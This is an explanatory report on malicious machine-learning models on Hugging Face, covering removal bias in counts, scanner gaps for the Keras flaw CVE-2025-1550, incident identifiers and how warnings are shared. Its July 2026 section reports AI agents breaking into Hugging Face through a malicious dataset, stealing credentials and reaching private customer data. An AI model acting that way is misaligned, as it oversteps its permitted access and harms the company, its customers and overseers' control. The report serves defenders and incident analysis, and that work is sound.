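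Removals also distort counts of attacks. If malicious models arrive at a steady rate, the number online is roughly the number uploaded per day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays up. If attackers upload 100 a month and the hub takes three days to remove each one, a snapshot will contain about ten. If the hub cuts the delay to one day, the snapshot will contain only three or four, even though attackers are just as active.

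Short-lived attacks are especially easy to miss. If the fake Privacy Filter was online for 18 hours, a single crawl at a random time in a 30-day month would have had a 2.5% chance of including it.

The same problem affects estimates of how fast the hub is growing. The average of 3,139 new repositories a day in 2025 comes from the creation dates in Erfan and colleagues' 2026 list, which leaves out repositories that had disappeared by then, so the real number must have been higher.

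A rough calculation suggests that many repositories may have disappeared from the hub. Wu and colleagues' crawl implies that about 4,076 new repositories were added each day up to the end of February 2026. At that rate, the hub would have gained 1.1 million more by Düzgün's scan on 26 November, but it grew by only about 604,000. Either uploads slowed considerably or as many as half a million repositories were deleted or made private, and it isn't possible to tell which from the totals alone.

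An analyst who has complete lists of a hub's repositories from two archived snapshots can look for repositories that appear only in the older one, then check whether their owners renamed them. Most of the rest will be abandoned experiments and student projects. But if a missing repository belonged to an account that later published malware, the analyst may be able to use its old file hashes to find copies that are still online.

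Published research data is a useful start. Laufer and colleagues' dataset covers 1.86 million models from 2025, and Longpre and colleagues released weekly download histories up to August 2025. Such archives can preserve names, tags and model cards, but nobody outside the hub is likely to save petabytes of weights every month. Saving only the small files, such as chat templates, configurations and Python code, would preserve much of the evidence analysts need and take far less storage.

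### Depending on one company's records

Outsiders can see only the data Hugging Face chooses to provide. The company sets request limits, defines what counts as a download, decides which repositories to remove, and has the only complete logs. It could change how it counts downloads at any time, and any long-running chart of model popularity might then show a jump unrelated to user behavior.

On 3 September 2026, Huang announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. He promised that the hub would remain open to models from every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware. He made no specific commitment about researchers' access to data or how the hub would count downloads.

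The purchase would also create a conflict of interest, because Nvidia would own the site that ranks its models against its competitors'. Huang describes Nvidia as the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models. Independent records would therefore be more valuable, although the conflict is not evidence that Nvidia would alter the figures. Researchers who save download counts and file hashes now can later check whether the data has changed.

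### What the July 2026 intrusion affected

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

The agents got in through a malicious dataset. It exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets for the hub, which let the agents run code on one of the company's machines. They then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of connected servers).

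*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype were involved. The agents reached five customer datasets that seemed related to AI benchmarks, as well as internal credentials, a database and some source code repositories.

The agents therefore clearly gained access to private data, but the evidence so far suggests that they did not change what the public sees. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it found nothing wrong when it checked its published software packages. Dubach adds that the company found no database writes from the machines it examined, but he points out that the absence of unauthorised packages doesn't prove that the agents lacked write access.

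Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew to be affected and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Later data may also be unreliable, because a change made with a stolen token looks like an ordinary edit by the owner.

This evidence doesn't justify discarding all hub data from July. Researchers who saved hashes before the intrusion can also check the files without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. Git calculates each commit hash partly from the files' contents and the previous commit, so rewriting an old version changes the hashes that follow. For large weight files, Git stores a SHA-256 hash in place of the contents. A researcher can download a file as it stood before 9 July, calculate its hash and compare it with the saved one. If the two match, the file is unchanged.

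Download counts and likes have no equivalent check. Someone who had saved them every day could look for a sudden jump during the intrusion, but a small change would prove little because Hugging Face's all-time totals sometimes fall anyway.

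## How does a finding become a warning that others can use?

Hugging Face had disabled the five malicious GGUF models by the day after Düzgün published his report on them. This prevented new downloads but did not remove the copies people already had, so Dobler (2026), in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, told readers to check which models were on their computers.

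### From an alert to a confirmed finding

After an alert, an analyst needs somewhere to examine the model without risking anything valuable. Ali and Case used virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and kept sensitive data off them. The ARTEX agent, by contrast, tested its credential stealer on a machine with real passwords. An analyst takes the same risk by opening a suspicious model on a laptop with a working access token.

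If the virtual test machine has no internet access, a payload that needs to fetch a second program will fail, and the model may look harmless. But internet access may let the attacker notice the connection or take control of the machine. A common compromise is to connect the machine to a fake server that answers requests and records them.

The analyst then looks for direct evidence of harm. For the reverse shell disguised as a Qwen2 model, Ali and Case could cite both the command inside the file and the system calls that followed when the model loaded. An automatic verdict is much weaker evidence, even with a confidence rating. GPT-5.5 labelled one harmless model malicious with high confidence because Python had searched the same folders twice while loading it.

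Before reporting the model, the analyst should save every file with its SHA-256 hash, the commit hash, the edit history, the account's ID and the time of collection. The commit hash matters most when a publisher has changed the files, as Mir2k did, because the repository's name alone doesn't show which version somebody has.

Removed files sometimes survive elsewhere. HiddenLayer's *Hugging Face Agent Intrusion Analysis* notes that Hugging Face had uploaded the files from the repositories under study to VirusTotal, where subscribers could still get them. An analyst shouldn't count on this, especially for a model of several gigabytes.

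### Reporting the model and finding copies

The first report should normally go to the hub's security team. Ali and Case reported all four of their real-world malware finds to Hugging Face. They also told Amazon Web Services (AWS) about the reverse shell, because AWS hosted the attacker's server, and AWS took action. Removing a model protects people who haven't downloaded it yet. Shutting down the server can also help people who have already loaded the model, because their computers can no longer connect to the attacker.

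Each hub or service with a copy needs its own report, which in the timdedid case included Ollama.

Outside researchers can't see who downloaded a model. Hugging Face may be able to identify users who were signed in, but anyone can download a public model anonymously. The warning therefore has to help people search their own machines. Hugging Face's Python library keeps downloaded models in a cache, with folders named after the repository and commit hash, so a company can search there first. It can also check its network logs and AI bills of materials for the repository's name.

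These searches miss files that someone has renamed or moved, so companies should also scan the contents of their model folders. For ARTEX, ThreatRoundup recommends running JFrog's two YARA rules over the cache and any shared model storage. For Mir2k, companies need a tool that looks for hidden bytes, such as Düzgün's gguf-radar, because ordinary antivirus software doesn't recognise the compressed program.

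Finding the file doesn't prove it did damage. The company still has to establish whether anyone loaded it, or in Mir2k's case ran the command, and then look for traces of the malware.

### What a useful warning contains

| Information | What to include |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Repository, commit hash and SHA-256 hash of each harmful file |
| Dates | When the analyst examined the model, counted downloads and last checked whether it was online |
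| Behaviour | What the analyst saw it do, under which operating system and library versions |
| Confidence | A separate rating for each conclusion, with reasons |
| People at risk | Anyone who downloaded the file, or only those who ran it |
| Indicators of compromise | Hashes, addresses and other traces, with a note of what each refers to |
| Advice | How to find the file, what to delete and which credentials to replace |

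The confidence ratings should be separate because an analyst can be sure that a program steals passwords without knowing who is behind it, as in the ARTEX case. A single rating for the whole report would hide that difference.

Dates keep a warning accurate after the situation changes. On 2 December, ThreatRoundup wrote that the five GGUF models were "all still online on Nov. 27". Hugging Face had since disabled them, so the sentence would have been wrong without the date.

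In its warning about the fake Privacy Filter, HiddenLayer explained clearly who was at risk. It published the warning on the day it found the malware, said the download count was probably inflated, and told anyone who had run either of two files on Windows to assume their computer was compromised. Düzgün, by contrast, claims more than 2,400 "victims" in his title, although he explains in his summary that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people.

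Indicators can also be hard to use. The ARTEX malware sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, so there was no separate server to block, and most companies that use models can't block Hugging Face altogether. ThreatRoundup suggests letting model servers download from the hub but not save changes to it. This would also stop similar malware from an account that nobody has reported.

### How long do detection and removal take?

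The recorded delays range from an hour to several days.

| Case | Upload to detection | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse shell posing as Qwen2 | 3 days, with 108 downloads | Within two days of the report |
| Fake MiniLM model | Within 1 hour, with 126 downloads | Time not published |
| Fake Llama model | 3 hours | After the report, time not published |
| ARTEX repositories | Same day | Same day |
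| First Mir2k model | 4 days | By the day after publication |

These five cases are too few to give a typical delay, and the delay can be measured from different points. Mir2k's first model was online for four days before Düzgün's scan, but its chat template had become malicious on the day of the scan. The hidden program therefore went unnoticed for four days, but the scan came on the same day the model began prompting users to run it.

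Ali and Case found the first three models with the same system. The drop from three days to one and three hours may still reflect only how long each model waited its turn, rather than progress.

The bigger problem is that researchers can measure how long an attack went unnoticed only after they find it. Suppose attackers upload ten malicious models on the same day, and researchers find six within a day and the other four after a year. A study at the end of the first month would report that every known attack was found within a day. Long delays do happen, as with one backdoor in a hosted application that went unnoticed for a year.

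Scanning old repositories whenever a new detection method becomes available, and adding the late discoveries to the earlier results, would give a better estimate. The estimate should also include the time from detection to removal. The reverse shell took three days to detect, and removal took up to two more days after the report. The model could therefore have been available for about five days even if Ali and Case reported it immediately.

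### One Keras flaw and four scanners

A finding can also reach some defenders much later than others. The best-documented example on Hugging Face is CVE-2025-1550, a flaw in Keras. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, describe how they found it and what happened after they reported it.

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive that includes a description of the model's layers. To rebuild the model, Keras looked up each layer by name without properly checking that the name belonged to a layer. An attacker could instead name a Python function that starts programs, and Keras would run it. This worked even in "safe mode", a setting meant to block dangerous code. Keras 3.9 fixed the flaw by allowing imports only from a short list of trusted modules.

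Several weeks after the flaw became public, the researchers uploaded their demonstration to Hugging Face, with the company's permission and without disguising it. Protect AI's scanner marked it "unsafe". JFrog's scanner and ClamAV reported no issue, and PickleScan reported only that the file was not a pickle.

Protect AI had announced in April 2025 that its scanner could detect CVE-2025-1550. ClamAV and PickleScan are not designed to examine Keras models, so they could hardly have caught the demonstration. JFrog's scanner is designed to examine them, and it caught other malicious Keras files in the same test.

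JFrog's delay was probably longer than "several weeks" suggests. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded the demonstration together with one for a later flaw that bypassed the fix in Keras 3.9, so they were testing the scanners after someone had found, reported and published that flaw. A JFrog researcher had independently reported part of the later flaw, but JFrog's scanner on the hub never finished checking its demonstration.

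Hugging Face shows the most severe result from any of its scanners, so visitors would still have seen a warning about CVE-2025-1550. The system worked much worse for Skops, a format for traditional machine learning models that Hugging Face promotes as secure. None of the scanners supported it, and Hugging Face labelled two working exploits "Safe". Such labels influence people; 39 of 53 practitioners surveyed said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners.

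Updating Keras protects users from the original flaw whether or not a scanner recognises it, but many people don't update. After version 3.9 came out, Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

Reporting the flaw to the right people can also take more than one attempt. The researchers found that Keras ignored safe mode without warning when it opened files in an older format. Google's security team declined to fix this, saying it no longer considered safe mode a reliable security barrier. The researchers then directly contacted the Keras developers, who fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3.

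### Is there an identifier for a malicious model?

The Keras flaw was easy to track because it had a CVE number, a shared identifier for a known software flaw. Software makers, researchers and other approved organisations assign these numbers under the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*. A company can use the number to find the affected versions, check its own software and confirm that different reports describe the same flaw.

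Most malicious models don't qualify for a CVE number. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* quotes a 2024 rule that general-purpose code written to be malicious must not count as a vulnerability, but a legitimate product that someone has maliciously modified may count. For example, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, republishes a record for CVE-2025-59330, which covers a compromised version of the NPM package error-ex. By the same reasoning, a trusted model could receive a number if an attacker hijacked it, but Mir2k's own uploads could not.

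The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a separate public database of malicious software packages, each with an identifier beginning with MAL. In OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*, a scanner reads a program's component list and identifies a compromised version of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, as MAL-2026-2144.

Two OSV records contain much of what a warning needs. *MAL-2026-5024* (2026) gives the package URL, affected versions, publication date and finder, and *MAL-2026-6489* lists hashes for individual files. Despite their names, the packages, @mlspace/model-registry on NPM and extra-huggingface on PyPI, are software packages rather than models.

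There appears to be no equivalent identifier for malicious models as of early December 2026. A package URL with a commit hash can identify an exact version of a model, but doesn't record that anyone found it malicious. The other systems in use have different purposes:

| System | What it identifies | What it can't tell a user |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw or, in some cases, a compromised product | Whether an attacker's new model is malicious |
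| MITRE ATT&CK | A general attack technique, such as using a command shell | Which model used it |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique for attacking or misusing AI systems | Which model used it |
| A company's threat codes | A type of problem that its scanner found | Whether another company found the same model |
| Incident database | An event described in prose | Often, whether a local file is the one involved |

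Ali and Case linked all eight of ModelShield's groups of behaviour to ATT&CK techniques, and Düzgün used both MITRE catalogues. This helps defenders who already have ways of detecting those techniques. But hundreds of unrelated models could share one ATT&CK code because they all start a command shell.

A scanner company's codes have the same limitation. One scan record from Palo Alto Networks carries the code PAIT-PKL-100, which applies to any pickle model found to run arbitrary code when loaded. The last scan listed was on 12 November 2024, so anyone reading the record now would also need to check whether the model has changed since.

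Incident databases can describe individual cases, but few seem to cover malicious models. PointGuard AI's entry *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* describes the two models that ReversingLabs found in 2025. PointGuard AI is a security company, and its entry draws partly on news articles, so an analyst should use it to find the original report.

OpenSSF's records would be a sensible starting point for a similar database for models. Their format already allows commit hashes in place of version numbers, which suits Hugging Face repositories because they use Git. The database would also need a rule for proofs of concept, since listing them as ordinary attacks would confuse people searching it.

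A system for sharing warnings would also need a way to correct mistakes, because most scanner alerts are false. In a 2024 version of OpenSSF's *Malicious Packages*, the maintainers promised to mark a wrong report as withdrawn and keep it in a separate folder. If only some versions of a package were harmless, they planned to list those versions in the existing report. Keeping the record is better than deleting it because a company that blocked the model can find out why the warning changed.

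### Who exchanges reports?

Most warnings about malicious models in 2026 have come from researchers and security companies, which report to a hub and then publish on their own websites. This works reasonably well for people who follow those sites, but less well for a hospital or a small company whose software includes a model that nobody there chose directly.

Several organisations exchange broader security information. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, published a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments. Industries also have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), whose members warn each other about attacks. The collaborative or an ISAC could pass on a report about a malicious model, but neither is a public database of such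 models.

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and could give no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported the same talk more optimistically, as progress towards creating the centre. A group already using the name AI-ISAC announced its launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), but it appears to be separate from the government's plan.

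A new centre may not be necessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using the groups that already exist. IT-ISAC has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is reasonable for malicious models. Many of them contain familiar malware, and the security staff who must remove it often already receive warnings about other software.

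Legal risk can discourage companies from sharing what they know. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, a new US government council omits liability protections that its predecessor offered. Health-ISAC's Errol Weiss said companies had relied on those protections to speak openly about vulnerabilities. Legal risk matters less for a researcher who finds a public model than for a company that would have to admit someone there had run it.

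### Should researchers publish immediately?

Together, the five GGUF models averaged roughly 400 downloads a day. At that rate, another week online would have added about 2,800 downloads, and at least some would have put more people at risk.

A private report to Hugging Face could have stopped those downloads, but it wouldn't reach people who already have the file. Warning them is the better reason to publish quickly, because they need to know before they next load it and may also have passwords to replace. Publication also helps other hubs find copies.

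Delaying a public warning can help investigators find the rest of a campaign before the attacker changes accounts or servers. But removing the first model may itself alert the attacker. The fake Qwen2 campaign, for example, resumed within days of the first takedown. Delaying the warning in that case would have helped only if the hubs had also left the malicious models online.

Publishing a detection rule may show attackers what to change. Ali and Case assume that attackers already test their files against scanners before uploading them, which is easy when the scanners are free. If so, withholding a rule would give limited protection and make the rule harder for other defenders to use.

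The case for delay is stronger when a report explains a new technique. Ali and Case say that the reverse shell disguised as Qwen2 used a packaging method that other researchers had already shown could evade scanners. They believe this was the method's first documented use in a real attack. The attacker may have learned it from that research, but could also have found it independently, since it relied on an old PyTorch feature.

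Düzgün faced a similar choice about the two GGUF hiding places that he had tested only in the lab. He described them and also released gguf-radar. People who use the tool are better protected, but attackers may now try methods they hadn't considered.

When researchers confirm that a model is malicious, it seems best for them to tell the hub first and publish the exact version, hashes and advice within about a day, even if the model is still online. Instructions for reproducing a new technique can wait until developers of the main scanners have had time to add a rule. If the flaw is in a library, its developers also need time to prepare a fix, as they did with CVE-2025-1550 in Keras. But researchers can't wait for everyone to install the fix before publishing, since many Keras users were still downloading versions from 2023.
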